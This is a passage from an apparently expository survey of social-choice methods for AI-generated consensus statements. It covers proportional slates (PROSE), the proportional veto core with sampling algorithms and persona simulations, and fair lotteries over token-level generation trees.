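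Suppose a coalition of 32 people, none of them matched yet, would all rate some 40-word statement 6. GEN searches only 80 per cent of the length it is given, so it is sure to consider that statement only when the length limit is 50 words. It then returns a statement that at least 26 people (0.8 × 32, rounded up) truly rate 5 or higher. DISC may underestimate those ratings by one level, but they still count as support once ℓ reaches 4. That is enough support, since a 50-word statement needs 25 people.

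The process must therefore match at least one member of the coalition before ℓ falls below 4. Her predicted rating is at least 4, and DISC may also overestimate by one level, so her true rating is at least 3. That is no more than three levels below 6, so the coalition can't block. The error β counts twice because DISC can underestimate ratings of a good statement when the process checks for support and overestimate ratings of a poor one when the process matches people to it.

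With these errors, the guarantee rules out some severe failures but permits many others. Thirty-two people who would all rate a 40-word statement 6 can't all end up with statements they rate 1 or 2. But if they would all rate it 4, they may all end up with statements they rate 1, because no rating on the scale is more than three levels below 4. On a six-level scale, the guarantee rules out nothing once 2β + δ reaches 5.

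### How much better an algorithm could do

Theorem 3.3 shows that no algorithm can improve on how Theorem 3.2 handles errors in the ratings. When d = 1, no algorithm can guarantee a value of b below 2β + δ, even if all statements have the same cost. When β = δ = 1, the proof uses a scale from 1 to 4. Each group has a statement that its members rate 4, but GEN may return one that they rate 3 and everyone else rates 1. DISC can then report a 2 for every person and every statement, since 2 is within one level of both 1 and 3. The algorithm can't tell who likes which statement, so it may leave a whole group with only statements they rate 1 when they could have had one they rate 4.

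The limit on d is slightly less tight. By Theorem 3.4, however large b is, no algorithm can guarantee d = 1/(μ(γ + 1/|W|)), where |W| is the number of statements on the slate. With γ = μ = 0.8, this is 1.25 for five statements and 1.47 for 20, compared with 1.56 in the guarantee, and the gap keeps shrinking as the slate grows. When all statements have the same cost, a modified algorithm closes the gap by accepting statements with slightly fewer supporters, but it must be given γ to set that lower requirement and μ to set the cost limit in its generative queries.

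Algorithm 1 uses none of the four error sizes, so an organiser can run it without knowing them. But anyone who wants to quote the guarantee needs them to calculate b and d.

### Simulated errors

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia also tested the algorithm in a simulation small enough to list every possible statement. Sixty participants had random positions on five issues, and a statement's cost was the number of issues it addressed. Without errors, neither variant violated exact costBJR in any of 100 trials. A third version, which added only statements that addressed all five issues, violated it in 31.

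With β = δ = 1 and γ = μ = 0.85, the complex variant violated the exact axiom in 45 trials, the fast variant in 65 and the third version in 98. With errors closer to the worst case, the complex variant violated it in 68 trials and the fast one in 81. The violations were on average much smaller than Theorem 3.2 allows. This suggests that typical errors do less damage than the theorem's bound implies, at least when opinions are random and the errors aren't concentrated on one group.

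### PROSE

The Proportional Slate Engine (PROSE) is a practical version of Algorithm 1 that uses GPT-4o. It needs only a word limit and some text from each participant, whereas the abortion survey also relied on participants' ratings of example statements.

GPT-4o tended to overrate short, generic statements, so the discriminative query prompts it for two scores from 1 to 6. One measures how much the person would agree with the statement, and the other measures how many details of her opinion it includes. The final score is the agreement score minus a fifth of a point for each point the detail score falls below 6. A vague statement with an agreement score of 6 and a detail score of 1 therefore gets 5, the same as a fully detailed statement with an agreement score of 5.

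For the generative query, PROSE groups people with similar views and has GPT-4o write a statement for each group, much as in the abortion survey, but now within a word limit. It tries several ways of forming the groups and keeps earlier drafts as candidates.

To save money, PROSE leaves out many of the queries in the theorems. For the drug reviews described below, it tried 17 lengths between 2 and 80 words, whereas even Theorem 3.1 requires all 80 even-numbered lengths up to 160. Some gaps matter little. For example, PROSE does not try a length of 14 words, but a coalition that wants a 14-word statement needs only one extra member to qualify at 16. Still, neither theorem would strictly apply to the slates PROSE produced, even if GPT-4o had answered every query perfectly.

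### Results on drug reviews and city improvements

Three of the four datasets each contained 80 online reviews and had a limit of 160 words. Two covered a birth control pill, one with evenly spread ratings and the other with mostly extreme and middling ratings. The third covered a weight-loss drug. The fourth dataset came from a Polis discussion about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, and had 41 participants and a limit of 164 words.

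Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia compared PROSE with four simpler methods. Two prompted GPT-4o once for a proportional slate, one with the participants' texts and one with only the topic. The clustering method grouped similar texts and wrote a statement for each group. The fixed-number version of PROSE produced five statements of any length, and its slates were two to three times as long as the others.

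The reviewers could not be asked to rate the slates, so GPT-4o rated them using a different prompt that made it reason step by step. The table shows the average rating, on a scale from 1 to 6, for the statements matched to each person. The percentages are the share of 100 sampled statements that would have let some coalition block the slate.

| Method | Birth control, even | Birth control, uneven | Weight loss | Bowling Green |
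|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 (19%) | 3.87 (14%) | 3.39 (10%) | 3.54 (5%) |
| PROSE, five statements | 3.05 (31%) | 3.11 (34%) | 3.20 (20%) | 2.76 (22%) |
| Clustering | 3.14 (30%) | 3.28 (23%) | 3.02 (17%) | 2.79 (37%) |
| Prompt with texts | 2.76 (65%) | 3.10 (36%) | 2.75 (39%) | 3.06 (13%) |
| Prompt with topic only | 2.58 (68%) | 2.77 (41%) | 3.15 (19%) | 2.54 (32%) |

PROSE had the highest average rating and the fewest violations on every dataset. Fourteen of its 16 advantages in average rating were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The two exceptions were on the weight-loss reviews, where the prompt that included no reviews came close to PROSE and did better than the prompt that included them. The comparison favoured the two single-prompt methods in one way, because the researchers used the evaluation ratings to match people to those slates but kept PROSE's own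 matching.

The percentages are less reassuring as evidence of proportionality. A single blocking statement violates the exact axiom, so all of PROSE's slates failed it by GPT-4o's ratings. The sampled statements were also drafts that PROSE had written during its run. PROSE had already compared many of them using its own predicted ratings, which may have made violations harder to find.

The slates are repetitive. Six of the 19 statements PROSE wrote for Bowling Green are about traffic. Slates can also include fragments, and one of the birth control slates ends with the one-word statement "Disappointing." Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia explain that short statements can prevent longer ones from getting enough support. Suppose 30 of the 80 reviewers would rate a 60-word statement 4, and a statement of that length needs exactly 30 supporters. If five of them rate a ten-word statement 5, the process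 adds that statement first and removes those five reviewers. The remaining 25 are too few to support the long statement, so they also end up with fragments.

### From an average error to a worst-case one

In their conference slides, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia say that establishing trust in the queries is enough to trust the whole process. For Theorem 3.2, that would require establishing numerical values for β, γ, δ and μ, which the tests of PROSE don't provide.

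They checked the discriminative query against the votes of 51 Polis users, taking five upvotes and five downvotes from each. The average predicted score was higher for the upvoted statements for 43 users, but not for the other eight. The separate evaluation prompt had the same success rate. This shows that the predictions contain information about people's opinions. But the test compares averages of five scores, and upvotes and downvotes can't be used to measure how many levels a prediction is off.

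A larger test with real ratings would not settle the matter either. If 500 randomly chosen predictions are all within one level of the true rating, a standard statistical rule lets us be 95 per cent confident that at most about 0.6 per cent of all such predictions are off by more than one level. A process that writes 500 drafts for 80 people makes up to 40,000 predictions, so about 240 could be off by that much, which is enough to misjudge all 20 members of a coalition on twelve drafts. The calculation also assumes that the test statements resemble the drafts, but the process picks drafts with high predicted ratings, and these are more likely to be overrated.

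Asking the model several times and combining the answers can reduce errors that vary between runs, but not a mistake that every run makes. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) considers repeated predictions of how a person would vote. If each prediction has at most a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the paper's formula gives a chance of at most about 1 per cent that a majority of 25 runs are wrong. But a model that misunderstands how a minority expresses itself may well do so in every run.

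However, the definition of β is stricter than the proof requires. The proof uses predicted ratings only for statements that GEN returned during the run, so β has to hold only for those. After a run, the organiser could ask all participants to rate the statements matched to them. With 80 people, this takes only 80 ratings, and the organiser could use them to find the largest overestimate among the matches, which could replace one of the two βs in 2β + δ. Measuring the other would mean asking people about the rejected drafts, of which there may be hundreds.

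No similar test exists for γ, δ and μ, because they compare GEN's statement with the best one that anyone could have written. As with exact queries, a better statement can show that the assumed values are wrong, but no experiment can confirm them.

### Later models of error

Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, face the same difficulty in a related setting. They want a chatbot to answer contentious questions by consulting simulations of individual people, for example ten out of 1,000. They consider the method of Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia too slow for live answers because it needs many model calls. Their method predicts where each simulated answer would lie in an embedding, selects a proportional set of simulations, and queries only those.

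Views are represented as directions, and disagreement is the angle between them. If some answer is within an angle β of the view of every member of a large enough group, at least one selected answer is within β + 2α + 4η of some member's view. Larger groups are guaranteed more such answers. The angle β measures how closely the group agrees, while α and η are errors. α is the largest gap between a person's view and her simulation's answer, and η is the largest error in predicting where a simulation's answer will lie. If β is 20 degrees and both errors are 5 degrees, the guaranteed angle is 50 degrees.

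Kraiczy and colleagues can measure η for a given question by running all the simulations and comparing their answers with the predictions. They can't measure α this way because it depends on what the real people think, so they assumed in their experiments that the simulations were perfectly accurate. The simulations represented 310 people from a discussion of US campus protests and a group of Reddit users who give personal advice. For every number of answers from three to ten, their method satisfied the proportionality axiom more often than random selection or ordinary clustering. It did worse as the number of answers rose, possibly because smaller groups then have a claim to an answer and prediction errors affect them more.

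Their guarantee also compares the selected answers only with those of other individuals, so it doesn't cover a compromise that is nobody's own view. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues instead compare a statement only with the distribution of statements that a model produces, so their guarantee doesn't assume that the model has found the best one.

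## A single statement that no coalition can veto

A slate protects a minority by giving it a statement of its own, but this doesn't help when the group needs a single text for all its members, such as a joint declaration. For such cases, Chooi and Gölz, with Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang, propose letting every coalition veto some of the statements it likes least, with larger coalitions allowed to veto more. A statement that no coalition vetoes counts as common ground.

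### Vetoes in proportion to size

The idea dates back to at least 1978, when the economist Dennis Mueller described a procedure in which the options are the status quo and one proposal from each member of a group. Members take turns striking off the remaining option they like least, and the last one left is no member's least favorite. *The proportional veto principle* (Moulin, 1981) extended the veto from individuals to coalitions.

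The proportional veto core (PVC) contains the statements that no coalition can block. Under Moulin's definition, as restated in *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020), a coalition blocks a statement if there is a set of other statements that every member prefers to it, and the coalition has enough vetoes to eliminate everything outside that set. With n participants and m statements, a coalition T can veto ⌈m|T|/n⌉ − 1 statements, which is just under its proportional share. In a Habermas Machine group with five members and sixteen drafts, one member could veto three drafts, two members six, and three members nine.

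To veto an option, the members of a coalition must all prefer the same set of options to it. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) shows that without this condition, every option could be vetoed. Suppose one person ranks three options a, b, c and another ranks them c, b, a. Each can veto the option she ranks last, which removes a and c. Both also prefer another option to b, but not the same one. If that were enough for a joint veto, b would be removed too.

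Moulin proved that the PVC is never empty when the list of statements is finite. He also proved that proportional vetoes are as strong as they can be. Any other system that gives coalitions of equal size equal veto power either has a core at least as large or sometimes lets coalitions veto every statement.

Whether minorities should have this much power depends on the decision. Ianovski and Kondratev imagine 60 people who prefer a to b and b to c, and 40 who prefer b to c and c to a. If the options are presidents, there is a good case for a, because 60 per cent of the public would constantly oppose b. If they are meeting times, b is better, because a would leave the hall half empty. If they are settlements of an armed conflict, a is unlikely to stop the fighting. A statement that claims to express common ground seems closer to the last two cases.

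### Measuring a set of unwritten statements

Moulin's definition counts statements, which is impossible when the universe of statements is infinite. Chooi and Gölz use probabilities instead. Let D be a fixed distribution over statements, such as the output of a language model for a particular prompt, and let μ(S) be the probability that a random draw from D belongs to the set S. A coalition T ε-blocks a statement a if there is a set S such that

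- every member of T prefers every statement in S to a, and
- μ(S) > 1 − |T|/n + ε.

With ε = 0, a coalition of 30 per cent of the participants can block statement a if they all prefer more than 70 per cent of the model's output to it. The ε-PVC contains the statements that no coalition can ε-block. A statement's critical epsilon is the smallest ε ≥ 0 at which it belongs to the ε-PVC, and lower values are better. It equals the largest value of |T|/n + μ(S) − 1 that any coalition can reach, or 0 if that value is negative.

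The slack weakens the guarantee. With ε = 0.1, a coalition of a tenth of the participants or fewer can't block any statement, because its members would have to prefer more than 100 per cent of the output to it. Even all the participants can block a statement only if they all prefer more than 10 per cent of the output to it. The winner may therefore be worse for everyone than a statement the model rarely writes, and a statement the model never writes doesn't count towards blocking at all. BJR has no such gap, but only because its theorem assumes that a model can find the best statement in the universe of statements.

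Without slack (ε = 0), the PVC can be empty. Suppose the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, each has a positive probability, and everyone prefers higher numbers. Every statement then has a better one, so all the participants together can block it. For any ε above 0, the ε-PVC contains at least one statement.

### Five participants, five statements

Three of five participants rank five statements in the order a, b, c, d, e. The other two rank them b, c, d, e, a. D gives each statement a probability of 0.2.

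| Statement | Strongest coalition against it | Statements they all prefer | Critical epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | The two in the minority | b, c, d, e | 0.4 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.2 |
| b | The three in the majority | a | 0, because 0.6 + 0.2 − 1 is negative |
| c | All five | b | 1 + 0.2 − 1 = 0.2 |
| d | All five | b, c | 1 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.4 |
| e | All five | b, c, d | 1 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.6 |

Only b is in the core. The Schulze rule chooses a, the majority's favourite, although 40 per cent of the participants rank it last. Borda's method chooses b, by 17 points to 12.

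For larger groups, nobody can go through all the coalitions, but Chooi and Gölz adapt a method of Ianovski and Kondratev's that finds the critical epsilon quickly when the list is finite and D is uniform. To test a, it builds a network of pipes. A pipe of capacity m runs from a source to each participant, and a pipe of capacity n runs from each statement other than a to a sink. A pipe of unlimited capacity connects each participant to every statement she likes less than a. If K is the smallest total capacity that someone would have to cut to stop all flow from source to sink, the critical epsilon of a is

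(2nm − n − K)/(nm) − 1.

In the example, n and m are both 5. The three majority participants have pipes to all four other statements, while the two minority participants have none because they rank a last. The minimum cut removes the three pipes from the source to the majority, so K = 3 × 5 = 15. The formula gives (50 − 5 − 15)/25 − 1 = 0.2, as in the table. The cut also shows who is blocking a, because it leaves in place the two minority participants and the four statements they prefer to a.

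Checking a whole slate is harder than checking a single statement. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Aziz, Guo and Lederer, 2026) extends the veto core to slates in which every item affects everyone, such as ten binding guidelines for a university department. The paper shows that a slate satisfying this version always exists, but checking whether a given slate satisfies it is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

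### Vote by veto on a random sample

To find a statement in the ε-PVC, Chooi and Gölz apply a veto procedure to a random sample. Their generative query only draws a random statement from D, and their discriminative query asks a participant which of some statements she likes least. Algorithm 2 works as follows:

1. Draw τ statements from D.
2. Choose a participant at random, and delete the remaining statement she likes least.
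3. Repeat step 2, choosing again from all participants each time, until one statement is left.

Theorem 4.1 guarantees that the last statement is in the ε-PVC with probability at least 1 − δ if

τ = (8/ε²) ln[(32/(ε²δ)) ln(32/(ε²δ))].

Suppose the sample contains one copy of each statement in the five-participant example, so there are four deletions. The first minority participant chosen deletes a. Everyone ranks the other four statements in the same order, with b first, so b wins. If all four draws pick majority participants, which has a probability of 0.6⁴ or about 13 per cent, they delete e, d, c and b, and a wins. Larger samples make such accidents rarer.

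The first of the proof's two steps shows that the winner, w, is in the PVC of the sample. Suppose a coalition T of the chosen participants could block w with a set S of sampled statements. Each member of T deleted a statement while w was still available, so she liked the deleted statement less than w. S can't contain any of these |T| statements or w itself. It therefore contains at most τ − |T| − 1 statements, which is too few to block w.

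The other step shows that the sample is representative enough. Each sampled statement outside the ε-PVC is blocked by at least one pair of a coalition and a set of statements. The sample has to be accurate enough for only one such pair per statement, even though there are exponentially many coalitions and infinitely many sets of statements. If the sample underestimates the coalition's share and the set's probability by no more than ε/4 each, the pair still blocks the statement within the sample, and the statement can't win. For each sampled statement, the chance of a larger error is at most δ/τ, so the total chance of failure is at most δ.

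The number of queries therefore does not depend on the number of participants or on D. The theorem also requires no assumptions about the structure of opinions, whereas the sample size for Process 2 depends on the VC dimension.

Theorem 4.1 assumes that every deletion is correct. The same counting argument can allow for mistakes, since each wrong deletion takes at most one veto from a coalition. If 5 per cent of deletions remove something other than the participant's least favourite remaining statement, the winner is still in the (ε + 0.05)-PVC with the same probability. The guarantee weakens less than in Theorem 3.2 for slates, where prediction errors count twice. But the 5 per cent could include every deletion by one small minority whose preferences a model predicts wrongly, and that minority would lose all its protection.

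### Writing common ground and recognising it

A random draw from D is in the ε-PVC with probability at least ε. To prove this, Chooi and Gölz let each participant in turn veto the part of D she likes least among what remains, up to a total probability of (1 − ε)/n. After all n participants have vetoed, statements with a total probability of at least ε remain. By much the same argument as for the sample, no coalition can ε-block any of them.

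If each draw succeeds with probability at least ε, the chance that all m draws fail is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). With ε = 0.1, 30 draws therefore contain a member of the ε-PVC with probability at least 95 per cent. Identifying that member takes far more under the formula for Algorithm 2.

| ε | Draws that contain a member with 95 per cent probability | Draws that Algorithm 2 needs to return one with 95 per cent probability |
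|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15 | about 2,400 |
| 0.1 | 30 | about 10,800 |
| 0.05 | 60 | about 47,900 |

Sixteen draws, the size of a Habermas Machine batch, give an ε of about 0.19 by the calculation in the middle column. So if the drafts were independent draws from D, at least one of the sixteen would very probably be reasonable common ground by this standard. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that a vote among sixteen drafts will select one, because the formula requires 67 draws even at ε = 1, where every statement qualifies.

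Part of this gap is inherent in the problem. Suppose ε is 0.1, half of the participants prefer x to y, the other half prefer y to x, and the model writes only these two statements. If the model writes x 62 per cent of the time, the half that prefers x can block y, because 0.62 is more than 1 − 0.5 + 0.1, so only x is in the ε-PVC. If it writes y 62 per cent of the time, only y is in the ε-PVC. An algorithm has to draw enough statements to tell these two cases apart. As ε shrinks, the cases become more alike and the number of statements needed grows in proportion to 1/ε². Chooi and Gölz prove a similar lower bound for discriminative queries, using two populations that lean slightly in opposite directions.

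Algorithm 2 matches both bounds except for a logarithmic factor, but this match concerns how fast the numbers grow, not how large they are at a particular ε. It therefore doesn't show that 10,800 draws are necessary at ε = 0.1, and a sharper analysis might reduce that number considerably. In the example with 62 per cent, taking whichever statement appears more often in about 45 draws is right about 95 per cent of the time.

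The discriminative queries are also demanding, because the first participant would have to find her least favourite among 10,800 statements. Chooi and Gölz show that pairwise comparisons can replace this question. The participant compares two statements, then compares the one she likes less with the next, and so on through the list. The whole run takes about 58 million comparisons. Chooi and Gölz also prove that, with n participants and n + 1 statements, no method can always find a member of the PVC in fewer than n(n + 1)/2 comparisons, which is the number this method uses on its sample. A run of the size the theorem requires would therefore have to rely on a model's predictions of what participants dislike. If people answer for themselves, the sample has to be much smaller.

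### The choice of distribution

D determines how much a coalition's agreement counts, so changing D can change the winner even if nobody's opinion changes. In the five-participant example, suppose a makes up 50 per cent of the model's output and each of the other four statements makes up 12.5 per cent. The minority still prefers b, c, d and e to a, but these make up only 50 per cent of the output, and the minority needs more than 60 per cent to block a. The majority can block b, because it prefers a to b and needs only more than 40 per cent. So a is the only statement in the core. The result changes when a's share passes 40 per cent, however the rest is divided among the other statements, as long as b gets some of it.

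Whoever chooses the model and writes the prompt can therefore influence the outcome without changing any votes. The theorem does not prevent this, because it holds for every D, including one that an organiser has designed to favour a particular position.

Treating all statements equally can give almost all the weight to statements nobody cares about. Chooi and Gölz imagine statements as points from 0 to 1, with 99 people who like only 0 and one who likes only 1. A uniform distribution gives these two points zero probability, and participants may end up vetoing both.

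Another option is to weight each statement by the total utility that participants get from it, after scaling each participant's utilities to the same total. Under this weighting, a statement is the only member of the ε-PVC if it has more than half of all the utility and more than half of the participants, by a margin of at least ε, rank it first. This makes popular statements harder to veto. But it requires knowing the participants' utilities for the whole universe of statements, and the procedure is needed because nobody knows them.

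In their experiments, Chooi and Gölz base D on the participants, with each statement written from the perspective of a randomly chosen person. A majority therefore contributes more statements, which gives it more weight. Suppose 100 people contribute one statement each. A majority of 60 prefers all of its own statements to the minority's, and the minority of 40 does the opposite. The majority can then block any minority statement, because 60 per cent of the people prefer 60 per cent of the statements to it.

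The minority still influences which majority statement wins. Suppose the 60 majority members all rank the majority's statements in the same order, and the 40 minority members all rank them in reverse. The minority can block the majority's favourite, because it prefers its own 40 statements and the majority's other 59. Only the 40th and 41st statements in the majority's ranking are in the core.

*Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) studies a more general core, in which each option has a weight that plays the same role as its probability in D. Equal weights give Moulin's core. Rossi (2026), in *Regularizing the Veto Core*, describes versions that weight each option by how many people rank it among their top k. When k is 1, the core favours majorities, and raising k gives minorities more protection. In the five-participant example with k =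 1, the weights are 0.6 for a and 0.4 for b, so a wins. The procedure would therefore select the majority's first choice here if each participant contributed only her favourite statement to D.

### What minority protection can cost

Strong vetoes can also lead to an outcome that is bad for almost everyone. Researchers measure this with metric distortion, which treats participants and options as points in a space. The farther an option is from a participant, the worse it is for her. Distortion is the participants' total distance from the chosen option divided by their total distance from the best one, in the worst case consistent with their rankings. Rossi reports that Moulin's core has a worst-case distortion of 2m − 1 for m options, compared with 3 for the core that counts only first places. No deterministic rule based on rankings can do better than 3.

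With 100 statements, 2m − 1 is 199. To see how this can happen, suppose just under 99 per cent of the participants are at statement a, and the 99 other statements are all together at a distance of 2. The remaining participants, slightly more than 1 per cent, are halfway between, at a distance of 1 from every statement, and happen to rank a last. There are enough of them to veto a, which raises the average distance to the chosen statement from about 0.01 to about 1.99. The veto depends only on rankings, so the minority can block a even though they hardly mind it and everyone else loves it.

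This makes a positive ε look less like a defect. With ε = 0.1, such a small coalition couldn't block statement a. An organiser who chooses ε also decides how large a minority must be to have a veto.

### A simulation with 100 personas

Chooi and Gölz tested several voting rules on groups simulated by a language model, gpt-5-mini. They drew the participants from 815 adult personas, which are invented people with detailed profiles based partly on US census data. They used six topics and ran the following procedure ten times for each:

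1. The model writes a statement of two to four sentences from the perspective of each of 100 personas.
2. Playing each persona in turn, the model ranks all 100 statements, by repeatedly choosing the ten it likes most and the ten it likes least.
3. The researchers draw 20 personas and 20 statements at random, four times, and each voting rule picks a winner from those rankings alone.
4. They calculate the winner's critical epsilon from the rankings of all 100 personas and all 100 statements.

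They used Ianovski and Kondratev's Veto-by-Consumption to represent the core because the winner of a vote by veto can depend on the order in which people take turns. *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) notes that, in a more general version of that procedure, every member of the core can win under some order. In Veto-by-Consumption, all participants act at once and at the same speed, each wearing down the remaining statement she likes least. The last statement to disappear wins. In the five-participant example, e disappears first, then a, d and c, and b wins.

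The researchers also asked a GPT model to write its own compromise. One prompt contained only the topic, another included the 20 sampled statements, and two more added the 20 personas' rankings or their profiles. The researchers scored each compromise by having gpt-5-mini place it in every persona's ranking, and they gave the compromise no weight in D.

The table shows the mean critical epsilon. Lower is better, although one sentence in the paper mistakenly states the opposite. Instant run-off repeatedly removes the statement with the fewest first-place rankings, and plurality counts only first-place rankings.

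| Method | Abortion | Electoral College | Environment | Healthcare | Policing | Trust in elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto-by-Consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0014 |
| Borda | 0.0075 | 0.0023 | 0.0014 | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.0025 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0040 | 0.0033 | 0.0030 | 0.0040 | 0.0033 |
| Instant run-off | 0.0203 | 0.0233 | 0.0086 | 0.0063 | 0.0133 | 0.0050 |
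| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0460 | 0.0142 | 0.0158 | 0.0268 | 0.0128 |
| Prompt with topic only | 0.0103 | 0.0093 | 0.0085 | 0.0080 | 0.0045 | 0.0200 |
| Prompt with statements | 0.0055 | 0.0108 | 0.0168 | 0.0090 | 0.0128 | 0.0238 |
| Prompt with rankings | 0.0030 | 0.0053 | 0.0080 | 0.0038 | 0.0025 | 0.0095 |
| Prompt with profiles | 0.0030 | 0.0060 | 0.0058 | 0.0040 | 0.0040 | 0.0105 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0108 | 0.0108 | 0.0082 | 0.0103 | 0.0072 |

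Veto-by-Consumption came close to zero on every topic with only 20 statements and 20 voters, far fewer than the theorem requires. Borda's method did best among the standard rules, and plurality did worse than a random choice on all six topics. Chooi and Gölz write that the prompted models did better than many standard rules, including Schulze, but their figures only partly support this. The prompt with rankings beat Schulze on abortion and policing but did worse on the other four topics, and the prompt with profiles beat it only on abortion and tied on policing.

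Models were also unreliable when they had to choose an existing statement. On abortion, a model given all 100 statements picked ones with a mean critical epsilon of 0.0013. When it was also given the rankings of 20 voters, the mean rose to 0.0593, about as bad as a random choice. The rankings seem to have interfered with the model's choice, even though a simple veto rule can use them to find common ground.

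An average can hide the failures that a fairness guarantee should prevent. On abortion, the Schulze rule's critical epsilon was about 0.14 at the 99th percentile, compared with 0.016 for Veto-by-Consumption. A value of 0.14 would occur if, for example, 40 of the 100 personas all preferred the same 74 statements to the winner. Borda's method did no better than Schulze.

The test was fairly easy, though, because the prompt in step 1 asked every persona for a "bridging statement" that finds common ground, so the sample probably contained few statements that a minority would find intolerable. A randomly chosen statement had a critical epsilon below 0.01 in 58 to 74 per cent of cases, depending on the topic. Ianovski and Kondratev found that even with random rankings, the core contained 73 per cent of the statements on average when there were 100 voters and 100 statements. With 101 statements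 it contained only 37 per cent, because each voter alone can then veto one statement. When many statements have a critical epsilon of 0, Chooi and Gölz suggest choosing the one with the highest Borda score.

They also compared the rules on real ballots, including rankings from the Habermas Machine experiments, Polish local elections and Eurovision. The order was the same, with Borda's method best among the standard rules and plurality worst. These comparisons used all the ballots and all the options, so they support the ranking of the rules but don't test the sampling procedure.

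### When the group leans one way

The prompted models did reasonably well in mixed groups, perhaps because developers train models to suit the general population. To test this, Chooi and Gölz repeated the simulation with only conservative or only progressive personas, identified by keywords in their profiles. The results on abortion differed most.

| Method (abortion) | Mixed group | Conservatives | Progressives |
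|---|---|---|---|
| Veto-by-Consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0013 | 0.0000 |
| Prompt with topic only | 0.0103 | 0.2775 | 0.0185 |
| Prompt with statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 | 0.0095 |
| Prompt with rankings | 0.0030 | 0.1980 | 0.0055 |
| Prompt with profiles | 0.0030 | 0.1065 | 0.0058 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.1751 | 0.1751 |

For conservatives, the compromise the model wrote from the topic alone had a mean critical epsilon of 0.2775, worse than the 0.1751 for a random statement. A value of about 0.28 would arise if 80 of the 100 personas all preferred the same 48 statements to the compromise. The model still did worse than random when it had 20 of the group's statements and the rankings, which is more worrying than doing badly when it knew nothing about the group. Only the prompt with profiles beat the random baseline, and its mean critical epsilon was about 80 times that of Veto-by-Consumption.

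The paper gives identical random baselines for conservatives and progressives on all six topics, so at least one set is probably wrong. A second baseline, which inserted a random statement from outside the group's own 100, was 0.1360 for conservatives. The prompts with the topic, statements or rankings also did worse than this second baseline, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the doubtful figures.

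The model's compromise on abortion thus suited progressives much better than conservatives. The same was true on the environment, where the topic-only prompt had means of 0.0035 for progressives and 0.0843 for conservatives. But the two groups had similar results on the Electoral College, and conservatives did slightly better on healthcare, so the model's bias varied by topic. Veto-by-Consumption avoided this bias because it chose among the group's own statements using the group's rankings.

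Those rankings were also simulated, and simulating them was difficult. When gpt-5-mini scored all the statements at once, it ranked them in almost exactly the reverse of the order it had read them, except at the lowest reasoning setting. Having it repeatedly choose the top and bottom ten fixed this, and 98 of 100 personas then had distinct rankings. But the rankings still changed when the model reasoned for longer, and the correlation between the two settings was 0.80. The conservative personas' dislike of the model's compromise is also the model's prediction of what conservatives would dislike, so the size of the effect among real conservatives is unknown.

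## A fair lottery over statements built word by word

A group may need one text even when no text pleases all its members. The proportional veto core still selects a statement, and participants who dislike it get nothing else. A lottery can instead give each camp a chance that its preferred text wins, with larger chances for larger camps. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) describe how to calculate a lottery over generated statements that no coalition could improve on with its own share of the probability. They presented the final version in 2026 at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems.

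### A model for every participant

The procedures in the earlier sections treat the model as a black box that returns whole statements. Blair and Larson instead use the probabilities that a language model assigns to every possible next token as it writes a text one token at a time. The possible texts form a tree in which the root is the empty text, each branch adds a token, and each path from the root to a leaf is a complete statement. The "MDP" in the title stands for Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step choices. Here, the state is the text so far and each choice adds a token.

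Blair and Larson keep the tree finite by limiting statements to L tokens and following only B possible next tokens at each point, so the tree contains at most B^L statements. The B tokens can come from a reference model given the issue and everyone's opinions.

Each participant also has her own model, in practice a language model prompted with her written opinion and asked for a statement reflecting only that opinion. Her utility for a statement is the probability that this model would write it, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The idea is that a model writing on Maria's behalf is more likely to produce a text that Maria agrees with.

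In an example from Blair and Larson, participant 1 wants solar power and participant 2 wants nuclear power. Each branch of the tree represents a phrase, and every statement begins with "We should".

| Statement | Participant 1 | Participant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| invest in clean energy with a diverse portfolio | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 |
| invest in clean energy prioritizing solar | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 |
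| go nuclear | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| wait and see | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The numbers are only illustrative. Participant 1's probabilities for the two ways of continuing after "clean energy" add up to 1.5, but real probabilities can't total more than 1. The diverse portfolio has the highest utility for both participants, so a fair lottery would always choose it. Lotteries become useful when no statement is best for everyone.

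### Each coalition's share of the probability

The axiom is the ex-ante core, where "ex ante" means before the draw. Blair and Larson take the definition from Fain, Munagala and Shah (2018), in *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods*. Let Uᵢ(p) be participant i's expected utility from the lottery p, which is the average of her utilities weighted by the statements' probabilities. With n participants, p is in the ex-ante core if there is no coalition S and other lottery q such that

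(|S|/n) × Uᵢ(q) ≥ Uᵢ(p) for every i in S, with a strict inequality for at least one member.

A coalition with a third of the participants therefore controls a third of the probability. It can block the lottery if its members would do better with that third and nothing from the other two-thirds.

Suppose three participants have these utilities for two texts.

| Participant | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
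| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Always choosing X gives the highest total utility, but participant 3 can block it alone. X gives her 0.1, whereas placing a third of the probability on Y would give her 0.9/3 = 0.3.

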